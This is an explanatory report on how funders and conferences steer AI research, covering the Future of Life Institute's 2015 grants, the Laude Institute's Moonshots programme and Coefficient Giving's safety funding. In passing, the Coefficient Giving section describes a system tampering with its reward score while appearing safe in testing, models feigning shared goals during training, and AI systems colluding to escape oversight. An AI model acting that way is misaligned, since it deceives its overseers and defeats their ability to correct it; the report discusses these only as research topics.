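# How funders and conferences divide AI research between benefits and risks

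## How funders and conferences steer research, and three reasons they give

Funders and conferences strongly influence which research on artificial intelligence (AI) gets done. Government agencies, charities and companies decide which projects receive money. Conferences affect which results other researchers read, because computer scientists publish much of their work at large annual meetings instead of in journals. Both usually announce what they want, set rules for judging proposals or papers, and choose among those they receive, rather than ordering particular results. Over the years, those choices determine which questions have datasets, trained researchers and career paths, and which remain little studied.

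A funder or conference needs a reason to prefer some research questions to others. That reason is called a "framing" here, and three framings are common in AI.

The public-goods framing prioritizes socially valuable results that markets undersupply. A typical project would be a free, carefully transcribed collection of speech in a language that no company finds profitable to serve. The Laude Institute, which funds computer-science research, takes a similar approach, as does the "Shaping AI" paper linked with it.

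The immediate-harms framing prioritises harms that AI already does to people, such as discrimination, surveillance or job loss. A project with this framing might test whether a crime-prediction program sends police to poor neighbourhoods more often than the crime there warrants.

Under the future-risks framing, research should prioritize severe dangers from more capable AI, such as loss of control or misuse that kills many people. One of the earliest grants of this kind went to Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The money came through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists the project among the winners.

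The public-goods framing focuses on benefits, starting from something useful that would otherwise be missing. The immediate-harms and future-risks framings both focus on risks, but their supporters disagree about which risks should take priority. A project can fit more than one framing.

### The instruments

A funder's most visible instrument is the request for proposals, a published invitation to apply for money on named topics. The funder's remit is the full range of work it will pay for. An exclusion rules out a type of work, as when the Future of Life Institute refused in 2015 to fund projects that aimed only to make AI more capable. A set-aside reserves part of a research budget for one purpose, so proposals on that topic compete only with each other. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, describes calls of this sort at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which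 reserve roughly $2–3 million for a topic as narrow as pediatric brain tumours.

Prizes and unrestricted grants leave more decisions to researchers. A prize pays for a result after someone has produced it, so the funder doesn't have to pick the right team in advance, but researchers bear the expense if they fail. An unrestricted grant funds an organisation and lets it choose how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Future of Life Institute general support in 2016 despite reservations about the institute's plans.

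Conferences give researchers attention and prestige. Their calls for papers list the topics they welcome. A conference may also be divided into tracks, each with its own call and often its own review criteria. Separate criteria matter because reviewers who look for a new algorithm may give a poor review to a good study of an algorithm's social effects. Organisers can also require a statement from every author. In 2018, Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers make authors consider the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote the proposal at length in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* because computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about harm.

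Awards present some papers as examples to follow. Sponsorship lets outside funders support part of a conference's programme. For example, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), one of the institute's grants supported a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### The 2015 letter and the grants that followed

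A case from 2015 shows most of a funder's tools for steering research in use together, and much of the present vocabulary comes from it. That January, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories observed that AI researchers had mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

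Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind all signed the letter. It was easy to sign because it speaks of ending disease and poverty and of avoiding "potential pitfalls", and never mentions extinction. Some people still called the research agenda behind the letter "anti-AI". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) rejected that description in the agenda itself, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

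Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute requested proposals for about $6 million of it. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Research on present problems also qualified for priority if the solutions were likely first steps toward long-term solutions. The institute expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, with the rest split equally between education and the combined area of law, ethics and economics. It wanted to fund projects that the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the military research agency DARPA and corporate laboratories would generally not support.

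Nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it had added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. In total, 37 teams won about $7 million. Besides Fallenstein's project, Kumar lists studies of AI's economic effects, human control over weapons, and how AI systems can explain their decisions. The term "beneficial" covered both present and future concerns.

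### Public goods in the strict sense

"Beneficial" and "for the public good" are terms of approval for things that help society. Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples of the four combinations of these two properties. An oil reserve is a private good because use depletes it and its owner can keep others out. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because use depletes them but nobody can keep the boats away. Satellite networks and academic journals are club goods because an owner can exclude outsiders, even though one more user leaves no less for the others. A stable climate is a public good.

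Something can be a public good in one sense but not the other. A licensed program that helps hospitals detect cancer may do a great deal for the public good, but it is a club good because its owner can refuse access. A free archive of chess games is a public good in the strict sense, whether or not society much needs it. A funder who wants to use the economic argument therefore has to show both that a result is valuable and that nobody else would pay for it.

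Suppose a dataset costs 10 to make and is worth 1 to each of 30 laboratories. Making it would produce a total benefit of 30 and a net gain of 20, but no laboratory will spend 10 alone to receive 1. They could split the cost, paying 1/3 each, but every laboratory can see that it would keep the whole 1 if it stayed out and the others paid. Economists call this free-riding. If a funder pays the 10, the laboratories get the full benefit without having to agree on anything.

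Small changes to the example remove the need for a funder. If the maker can restrict access to the dataset and sell it for 0.5, thirty sales bring in 15, so a company has reason to make the dataset as a club good. If one laboratory values the dataset at 12, it will pay the whole 10 itself, and the others will benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues raise the similar possibility that powerful states may supply some AI safety for their own sake, whatever others contribute.

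### Safety research fits the definition, up to a point

The same arithmetic applies to a published test that reveals when an AI system is hiding dangerous behaviour. Like the dataset, the test can be used by any developer without being used up, and nobody can keep it from those who did not pay. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this reasoning to human ratings that train a model to be less harmful: the ratings protect people who paid nothing for them, so each developer is tempted to let others collect them. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny's 2007 argument that extinction risks are market failures, because no individual gets a perceptible benefit from paying to reduce them.

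A project on loss of control can fit the future-risks framing because of its topic and the public-goods framing because of how it is justified. Similarly, a free tool for auditing biased hiring software can fit both the immediate-harms and public-goods framings. Because the framings overlap, a funder's choice of words may show little about what it will pay for.

This argument has limits because markets do pay for some safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws on the economics of product safety, where scholars generally accept that companies have commercial reasons to make safe products. Those reasons weaken when buyers cannot tell how safe a product is, or when the harm falls on people who never bought it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses game theory to model one company that supplies a language model and several rivals that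 build on it. Competition generally leads the rivals to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of what it spends.

The shortage is probably worst in exploratory work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to its high upfront costs and to results that spill over to others, and concludes that public grants remain essential. A funder persuaded by this still has to work out which projects companies would do anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises further questions for governments and philanthropists, including whether the research could do harm. One reason for concern is that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. The 2015 exclusion of projects that aim at capability offers little help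 in judging projects that advance both safety and capability.

A funder can also let laboratories indicate what research they need. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that government top up developers' contributions to safety research through "quadratic finance", a formula that favours projects with many contributors. In its usual form, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Ten laboratories that each gave 0.1 units of money towards a dataset costing 10 would secure the full amount, with the government paying 9. A single laboratory that gave 1 would get no top-up. The drawback is that developers would set the agenda, rather than the people AI might harm.

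### How far money changes what scientists study

All this assumes that funding influences what researchers study. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) measured how much it does, using data from the NIH, the largest single funder of biomedical research. Besides funding ideas that scientists propose themselves, the NIH issues the targeted calls described above. Myers scored how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that rates two texts as similar when both focus on the same rare topics. He then compared these scores with scientists' decisions about whether to apply. Scientists who applied to a call far from their earlier work accepted the trouble of changing direction for a chance at the money, while for those who ignored a generous call, the money was not enough. From many such decisions, adjusted for the expected number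 of competitors, he calculated how much more money it takes to attract scientists to topics further from their earlier work.

Shifting a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the paper put this at an extra $1 million a year, in an abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018).

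One standard deviation is a short distance between research projects. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. It lists three possible next projects, one at the average distance from that work and the others one standard deviation above and below the average. All three are in virology: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. On another scale, Myers estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant pays.

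When scientists decide whether to apply for funding, similarity to their past work also matters far more than the amount offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. A targeted call therefore mostly attracts people whose work was already close to its topic.

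Myers compared applicants to targeted funding calls who had equally good proposals but different chances of winning because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the aims of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. Targeted calls also seem to draw more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may more than offset the extra cost.

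It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. A biomedical laboratory may own single instruments that cost over $100,000, which make it harder to change topics. AI researchers can often study a new question with the same code and computers, so changing direction is plausibly easier for them. They can also leave for well-paid jobs in industry, which weakens the influence of any grant. Myers studied scientists with a record of publications, whereas a young field grows partly through students who have no earlier direction to abandon.

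The length of a grant may matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed academics about hypothetical grants and found that longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on other academics.

The 2015 grants provide some evidence from AI itself, which looks rather like the NIH pattern. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had grown more worried about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety while the researchers continued work they would have done anyway. Many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, less than a graduate student costs. Even if changing direction in AI cost a tenth of Myers's $1 million a year, $60,000 would not cover it.

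Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the call and later joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. Another eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy was judging a programme it had helped fund, and it held these views with low confidence.

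The letter may have had more influence than many of the grants. Partly because of the letter, an NSF programme director contacted Stuart Russell, one of its signatories, who then argued for similar language in an NSF call for proposals.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Researchers often call the immediate-harms and future-risks agendas "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels conflate how advanced the AI systems under study are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each of these is a matter of degree, and none determines the others. They cite a career guide by Miles Brundage that defines near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced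 AI.

For a funder, the cost of the confusion is that some work belongs to neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of present-day algorithms that entrench inequality for generations: the technology is current and the effect is very long. Effects five to ten years away get lost in the same manner. (They say openly that their own research sits in this gap.)

The labels also lead to bad arguments. Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. The two sides disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed, which the survey did not address. Some critics go further and call long-term concerns a distraction from present harms.

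Dropping the labels would not end the disagreement. The most extreme possible effects tend to be the least certain, so a funder that wants to address more extreme effects usually has to accept less certainty. People make this trade-off differently because they disagree on moral questions, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than those who will live later, and on factual questions about how fast AI will advance. But funders and conferences can at least state which of these questions their remits answer.

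*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review, covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Because the definition depends on capability rather than timing, the report includes loss of control as well as AI-made scams and non-consensual intimate images, which are already well documented. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio's stated reasons are that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, are looking at the broader concerns.

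## The Laude Institute: paying for AI research as a public good

The Laude Institute is an American non-profit that funds computer-science research meant to benefit society. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, started it and pledged $100 million. Its main programme, Moonshots, grew out of a paper he wrote with eight co-authors. Several of them later helped choose the grants, so the paper can be compared with what the programme did.

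Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues wrote *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2025) mainly for other researchers. They were tired of the debate between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "doomers", who expect it to end in catastrophe. On the project's website, Shaping AI, they compare this debate to early arguments over television and nuclear power. In a longer version of the paper from December 2024, they had described the two extremes as leaving AI to the market and overregulating it. That is a different disagreement, since a person can expect catastrophe and still think regulation would fail. They ask what AI could do for people if researchers aimed for it, and don't try to refute either side. Answering that question wouldn't settle whether the doomers are right.

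### Why self-driving cars rank low

Cuéllar and colleagues picked seven areas where they thought new academic research could increase AI's benefits: jobs, education, healthcare, science, entertainment and the media, news and social networks, and a mixed area that includes government, national security and open-source AI. They gave self-driving cars lower priority because, although the cars may have a large impact, industry already invests billions of dollars in them.

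This reasoning concerns what a funder adds beyond what would have happened anyway. Suppose one result would be worth 100 to society and has a 90% chance of arriving without the funder's help. Paying for it adds 10 at most. Paying for a result worth only 30, with a 20% chance of arriving anyway, could add 24.

The rule tests for undersupply, which is common among public goods but is not part of how economists define them. It favours work that nobody else will pay for, whether or not the maker could keep outsiders from using the result. Laude brings its projects closer to the economists' definition by having its teams share their work as open source. Applying the rule also requires forecasting what companies will do, and the authors explicitly make the comparison with companies only for cars, although companies also sell AI to hospitals and schools.

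The authors set four guidelines for all the areas. They want AI to make workers more productive rather than replace them, and to take on the drudgery in a job first. They expect its effects to vary by country, because rich countries worry about AI displacing doctors and lawyers while poorer ones have too few of either. They also want careful evaluation, with randomised trials where possible and monitoring after release.

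The remaining guideline is to aim for higher productivity in fields where it would create jobs. These are fields where demand is elastic, meaning that people buy much more when the price falls. If AI doubles each worker's output and the price halves, a field whose customers buy three times as much will need 1.5 times as many workers. If they buy only 20% more, it will need just 0.6 times as many. The paper cites American programmers, who became far more productive between 1970 and 2020 while their number grew about elevenfold, and farming, where jobs fell by three quarters between 1940 and 2020. These outcomes are clear in hindsight, but it is much harder to predict whether demand for software will grow as fast as AI increases programmers' output.

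### Four of the 18 milestones

The authors proposed 18 milestones and expected researchers to reach many of them within three to five years. They specified one, Rapid Upskilling, in enough detail to judge a winner. The prize is $1 million for a course of three to six months that raises the pay of full-time workers earning $30,000 or less by at least $15,000 a year. At least half of those who start must finish, at least half of the finishers must get the raise, and at least 100 people must get it in total. Organisers must prove the raises with pay records and estimate what it would cost to train hundreds of thousands of people.

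A course could therefore win with 400 entrants, 200 finishers and 100 successes, or one success for every four entrants. The rules compare workers' pay before and after the course but don't require a control group. People who sign up for a demanding course may be unusually ambitious, and some would have found better jobs without it. A randomised trial would separate the effect of the course from the effect of ambition, and the paper's guideline recommends one.

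The Worldwide Tutor would run on smartphones and teach every child in their own language and culture. Its designers intended it mainly to help teachers with classes of mixed ability, and they had good reason to focus on teachers. IBM had spent $100 million on an AI tutor that many students wouldn't use. Salman Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, told them that perhaps 15% of homes would welcome even the world's best human tutors for free.

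A proposed Disinformation Detective Agency would detect AI-made images. If anyone could use the detector, forgers could keep adjusting a fake until it passed, so the proposal is for international organisations to hold the tools and give verdicts on request, much as sport handles doping tests. The economic definition of a public good is hard to apply here, because the verdicts could meet it but the detector works only if its owners exclude people from using it.

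The Scientist's Aide would find and summarise new papers and help with grant applications and progress reports. A more powerful version, the Scientist's Collaborator, would take part in the research itself. The paper cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

### Who pays when research fails

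Under the proposal, the first team to reach each milestone would win a prize of $1 million or more, announced in advance. A prize shifts the loss from a failed attempt from the funder to the team. Suppose an attempt costs $400,000 and has a one-in-three chance of success. With a grant, the funder pays $400,000 and usually gets nothing. With a $1 million prize, the team spends its own $400,000 for an average return of about $333,000, so it has a reason to try only if it also expects fame or sales. A $1.2 million prize would let the team break even on average. The funder would then pay an average of $400,000 per attempt, the same as with the grant, but the team would need enough money to survive a probable loss.

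If five teams compete for a prize, the funder still pays only one prize, but each team's chance of winning falls and some of the work is duplicated. Prizes therefore suit goals that several well-funded groups could reach, and where a judge can easily tell whether a team has succeeded.

In support of prizes, the paper lists 18 past examples. Sponsors had paid 12 in full, after a median of three years, and one in part. Two had ended without a winner and three were still open. These results may overstate how often prizes succeed, because the authors chose the examples and most came from one organisation, XPRIZE. The US government alone has supported more than 1,300 such prizes, which would make a better sample.

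Cuéllar and colleagues also propose two other ways to fund research. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product that doesn't exist yet, as the US government did with COVID vaccines. The developer still bears the risk of failing to make the product, but has a buyer if it succeeds. For topics with little research, they recommend five-year labs. A lab would help define the prize in its area but could not win it, so that its success would depend on how well it helped others compete.

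### The first round of Moonshots

The Laude Institute began with grants, so it bore the risk of the early work. Its *Moonshots* call offered two unrestricted grants of $250,000 in each of four areas: civic discourse, science, frontline healthcare and workforce reskilling. Winners had six months to write a vision paper, build an open-source proof of concept and propose a lab costing $10 million or more over three to five years. They also had to design a benchmark and a prize for others to pursue later.

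The call opened on 18 June 2025, with abstracts due on 25 October and full proposals on 25 November. Laude announced the winners on 15 April 2026. The Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) gives the number of proposals as 125 in one place and 120 in another, from more than 600 researchers. The eight winning projects were:

| Area | Institutions | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Science | UCLA | A system that makes and proves mathematical conjectures |
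| Science | University of Chicago | AI weather forecasts for regions with little data |
| Healthcare | Stanford | A simulation of how mammalian embryos develop |
| Healthcare | UC Berkeley and UCSF | JupyterHealth, open software that combines data from wearable sensors and medical records |
| Reskilling | Stanford | Measurement of AI's effects on more than 20 types of job, and tools to assist workers |
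| Reskilling | Carnegie Mellon | An AI instructor for physical skills such as drone repair |
| Civic discourse | Harvard and MIT | Structured online deliberation for at least 0.5% of Americans |
| Civic discourse | Cornell | AI assistants, moderators and an independent auditor for online discussion |

The Laude Institute also gave $200,000 to each of four runners-up and $100,000 to each of 13 honourable mentions. In total, 25 teams received $4.1 million, so about one in five proposals got some money.

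The Chicago project fits the public-goods framing best. Any number of farmers can use the same forecast, and companies have little incentive to serve poor farmers. Laude says the team has already reached 38 million farmers with better monsoon predictions, and it estimates that better forecasts are worth $3 billion to Indian farmers. The UCLA project fits the framing less well because AI companies were already working hard on mathematics.

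In October 2026 the eight teams presented their plans at a "Demo Day" in San Francisco. Laude then chose four labs, the maximum its call allowed. One was the JupyterHealth team, now called the Center for Edge Medicine (2026), which announced a $10 million award. The center will start with patients at UCSF, using a new model of care for linked heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and will develop its software openly so that other health systems can adapt it.

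### The case for the framing

AlphaFold is the best example for the undersupply argument. DeepMind, a company, built this AI system to predict protein structures, and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it. Jumper told the authors that a crucial ingredient was the Protein Data Bank, a shared repository that scientists began in 1971 and that now holds more than 200,000 structures. The company's breakthrough therefore depended on decades of work on a shared resource. But the example supports funding datasets more than funding AI systems, and none of the 18 milestones has a dataset as its main product.

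David Patterson, the Turing Award winner who chairs Laude's board and its selection committee, traces more than a trillion dollars of economic value to $100 million of public investment in his Berkeley labs, where small teams worked to firm deadlines. Even a hundredth of that value would be an excellent return. But Patterson is judging his own labs, and industry might have developed some of the same technology later.

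Failure is easier to see with a concrete target than with a broad aim such as to "benefit society", where funders can call almost any result a success. For example, nobody can claim that a course deserves the upskilling prize if its students' wages stay flat.

The framing also attracts people who agree on little else about AI, since hardly anyone opposes better medicine. The authors interviewed two dozen experts, including Barack Obama and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Support is broad among prominent people, but the wider public may have other priorities. According to Aspen Digital's *Intelligence in the Public Interest*, people around the world rank food security first among the United Nations' development goals. Food is not one of Laude's four areas, although the Chicago forecasts would help with food security. Mihai (2025) reports in *Shaping AI for the People* that when Dean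 and Patterson presented their ideas to young and eminent researchers in Heidelberg, the audience chose deepfakes and misinformation as AI's most important challenge for the next decade.

### Who decides what is good

A definition of social good has to exclude some work, and the milestones do this unevenly. The upskilling prize has exact thresholds. For the civic-discourse platform, the authors suggest measuring the range of topics and the tool's effectiveness, but they don't say what effect would count as success. They leave such details to the labs, which is reasonable for a new field but lets researchers set their own standards. Laude is also developing an index of researchers' impact, based partly on successful start-ups and recognition inside large companies. Markets already reward both, so a funder of undersupplied work has little reason to count them.

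Some of the problems are institutional, and better software may do little about them. The authors say that changing to a well-paid job is much easier in Canada than in the United States, where health insurance depends on employment and unemployment insurance lasts at most 26 weeks, compared with 45 in Canada. An AI tutor would not change either of these policies. The authors also concede that retraining adults has a poor record, and they reject government subsidy as the long-term answer to job disruption. They want teachers to set the targets in education, and they propose policy changes alongside the milestones, but Laude's prizes and labs fund the technology.

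The evidence on civic discourse is more encouraging. In one study, people on opposing sides of an issue understood each other much better when an AI system suggested more diplomatic wording. In another, conspiracy theorists often changed their minds after discussing the evidence with an AI. Both suggest that the tools can improve a conversation. But they may not reduce polarisation across a country, because the people who most need a mediator may not want one, just as students didn't want IBM's tutor.

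A further objection is that the people behind the programme have ties to Google. Dean is its chief scientist, Patterson also works there, and co-author John Hennessy chairs its parent company. Their estimate that AI uses less than 0.15% of the world's electricity shows how this can matter, because it multiplies data centres' 1% share by AI's share of Google's own computing energy in 2019–2021, before the chatbot boom.

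Anticipating concerns about industry money, Cuéllar and colleagues promised that an independent committee of research leaders would choose the grants, as professional societies do for awards that companies sponsor. In the blog post *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a scientist who has studied industry's influence on technology research, argues that the committee was far from independent. Its 27 members included Konwinski, the main donor, as well as Dean, Hennessy and senior figures from Microsoft and DeepMind. Committee members could also win grants, and according to Laude's own lists, five of them belonged to four of the eight winning teams. Bak-Coleman counts 13 academics on the committee who likely applied, eight of them on teams that received some money.

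The conflict of interest is real, though it doesn't show that the committee chose bad projects. Laude wanted leading experts in each field, who often have the best proposals. Members may have stepped out when their own proposals came up, but the rest of the committee would still have been judging a colleague's work. The Edge Medicine team, which won one of the largest awards, included no committee members.

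Bak-Coleman's deeper point is that companies don't need to corrupt anyone if they can support honest researchers whose topics suit them, as when a sugar company pays for studies of exercise and obesity. He sees workforce reskilling as such a topic because it takes for granted that AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since a government worried about job losses might choose the same topic. Still, a reskilling programme starts from the assumption that workers should adapt, while a union might prefer research on how to bargain over the introduction of AI.

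### Was public money missing?

The authors wanted technologists' philanthropy to pay for the work, partly because US government funding had become unreliable. In *Shaping AI for the Public Good via the Berkeley Lab Model*, a talk at MIT, Patterson and Konwinski likewise said Laude would use money from people who had prospered in the tech industry. Yet Bak-Coleman reports that the National Science Foundation contributed $17.25 million to Moonshots. He puts the total for both rounds at about $44 million, so taxpayers supplied nearly two-fifths of the money.

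Companies and governments were already funding work similar to the Scientist's Aide. By late 2026 commercial AI models could find and summarise papers, draft reports and carry out long research tasks. In mathematics they had gone well beyond the aide and solved famous open problems. Companies paid for these models because they expected to sell them. Governments were also spending on AI for science. NSF announced a $400 million investment linked to a national network of automated laboratories, with more than $20 million in additional money from the Astera Institute, a philanthropic funder. Laude's best remaining argument for funding the aide is openness, because a charity can pay for tools that other scientists are free to inspect and change. Patterson complains that private labs draw the best researchers into closed work.

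By late 2026 AI models could explain most subjects well, but winning the Rapid Upskilling prize also requires somebody to recruit low-paid workers, support them through the course and find employers who will hire them. Because the rules count a full year's income after the course, even a three-month course would need 15 months to produce a result. Outside money could plausibly decide whether anyone runs such a course, as few low-paid workers can afford to finance an experiment. For a course with 400 entrants, the $1 million prize comes to $2,500 each, and the organisers receive it only after spending their own money.

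Reliable evidence about which reskilling courses work would be a public good, though the course itself would not be one in the strict sense, since a provider can charge for a place. Stanford's reskilling project includes randomised trials from the start, so it is a good use of the money. However, Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic is putting $200 million into the same area. Self-driving cars were given lower priority because they attracted private money, and by the same rule reskilling ought to move down somewhat too.

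### Research without a product to show

A few of the 18 milestones address harms, including the detector for fake images and a practical procedure for auditing AI systems. None concerns keeping a highly capable AI under human control or preventing its use in a mass-casualty attack, although the authors call for safety testing in critical infrastructure and mention the danger of specialised weapons. Laude's first four areas cover a narrower range and do not include the audit milestone.

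The format also favours things that a team can build and demonstrate. A study that advises a city against buying a crime-prediction system may greatly benefit its residents, but it would give a team little to show at a Demo Day. The format also disadvantages long-term maintenance of shared data, because Laude prefers labs that close on a fixed date. The Protein Data Bank, for example, took decades to become valuable.

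Laude's entry rules exclude many people who might propose such work. A project's leader must hold a permanent research post with a computer-science affiliation in the United States or Canada. A sociologist without that affiliation can join a team but not lead it, and a researcher based in Kenya cannot lead one either. Among the winners and runners-up, the project most clearly about governing AI was Johns Hopkins's "Building AI for Democracy and Democracy for AI", which received $200,000.

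## Coefficient Giving: funding research on future risks

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its AI programme looks for disasters that too few people are trying to prevent, unlike the Laude Institute, which looks for useful things that nobody is building. Coefficient also supports about a dozen causes in all, including malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and housing reform, so its staff have to explain why research on AI risks should receive money that could go to the others.

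### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives three criteria for choosing causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money others give the problem. Tractability is whether more money could bring significant progress. The criteria are a proxy for cost-effectiveness, which is hard to estimate directly for a whole field.

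Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. Suppose a 1% larger research budget would cut deaths from either disease by the same percentage. The increase for cancer would save eight times as many lives but cost 100 times as much, so a dollar would save 12.5 times as many lives in tuberculosis research. A dollar would do more good in cancer research only if that research were more than 12.5 times as tractable.

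The method is less reliable when importance depends on a probability. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. At that price, $10 million saves 2,000 people. Suppose the $10 million instead went to an AI safety field that already spends $500 million, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that 2% more money for the field lowers this chance by one part in 10,000. The expected deaths are 80 million, and the grant prevents 8,000 of them, four times as many as the health programme. The two options are equal if the chance of catastrophe is 0.25%, and at 0.1% the grant prevents only 800 expected deaths, fewer than the health programme.

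All the AI figures in that example are invented, and nobody has data good enough to reliably distinguish 1% from 0.1%. A change in neglectedness can also reverse the ranking. If the field already spent $5 billion, the same $10 million would be a tenth as large relative to existing spending, and its effect might also shrink to 800 lives.

Coefficient divides its money between very different aims according to how much weight its staff give each underlying worldview, rather than letting one such calculation decide the whole budget. Within each portfolio, staff try to use shared units. They don't use a single unit to compare everything because, according to Berger, that usually leads to all-or-nothing answers. Dividing the budget keeps some money for both malaria nets and AI safety, whether guesses about AI are bold or cautious, though the size of each share is still a matter of judgement.

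Coefficient has come to give more weight to importance and less to tractability, because some causes that looked hopeless, such as loosening American zoning laws, later made rapid progress. This favours AI safety, since tractability was the weakest part of the original case for funding it.

### The argument in 2016

Holden Karnofsky made that case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote in 2016 while leading Open Philanthropy. He was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had moderate confidence that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10%, and high confidence that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm and didn't think the risks that worried him applied to the systems of the time.

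Karnofsky gave priority to misuse by authoritarians or terrorists and to accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. He ranked job losses from automation lower because they would probably arrive gradually, giving society time to respond, and because they were less extreme and somewhat less neglected. Most of the immediate-harms agenda would also rank lower by these criteria.

One of his examples of an accident involved a system that learns by trying to maximise a score. If it became capable enough, it might find that it could tamper with the score instead of doing the task. It might look safe in testing because it would only be able to tamper with the score later.

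Karnofsky had long worried that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He changed his mind partly because, if transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years, the methods of 2016 might still be relevant when it came. He was also persuaded by conversations with researchers, which had turned up technical problems that people could study straight away. Even if the first projects proved useless, he expected them to increase the number of people who understood the subject.

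### From a $40 million call to a $160 million grant

By 2025 there were many more such people, and the funder could publish a detailed list of the research it wanted. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million.

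The staff grouped the 21 areas into five clusters:

- attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses
- studying sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training
- making the inner workings of models visible
- developing theories that predict how a model will behave
- alternative approaches, including entirely new research agendas

Coefficient Giving marked eight research areas as favourites, including "control evaluations", which test whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight. It set a high standard for funding three areas, including conceptual work on future risks and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

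Coefficient Giving's staff wanted to prepare for AI that could outwit its makers, but most of the projects they favoured were experiments on existing language models, with results that other researchers could check. It is uncertain whether those results will apply to much stronger systems, and the staff expected many current techniques to fail at some point.

A single grant in July 2026 was four times the budget of that call. It went to Resolution, a non-profit established in June under Geoffrey Irving to pursue what it calls rigorous alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring success and the need for computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theory and experiments, and hopes to raise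 money from other donors once it can show that this works.

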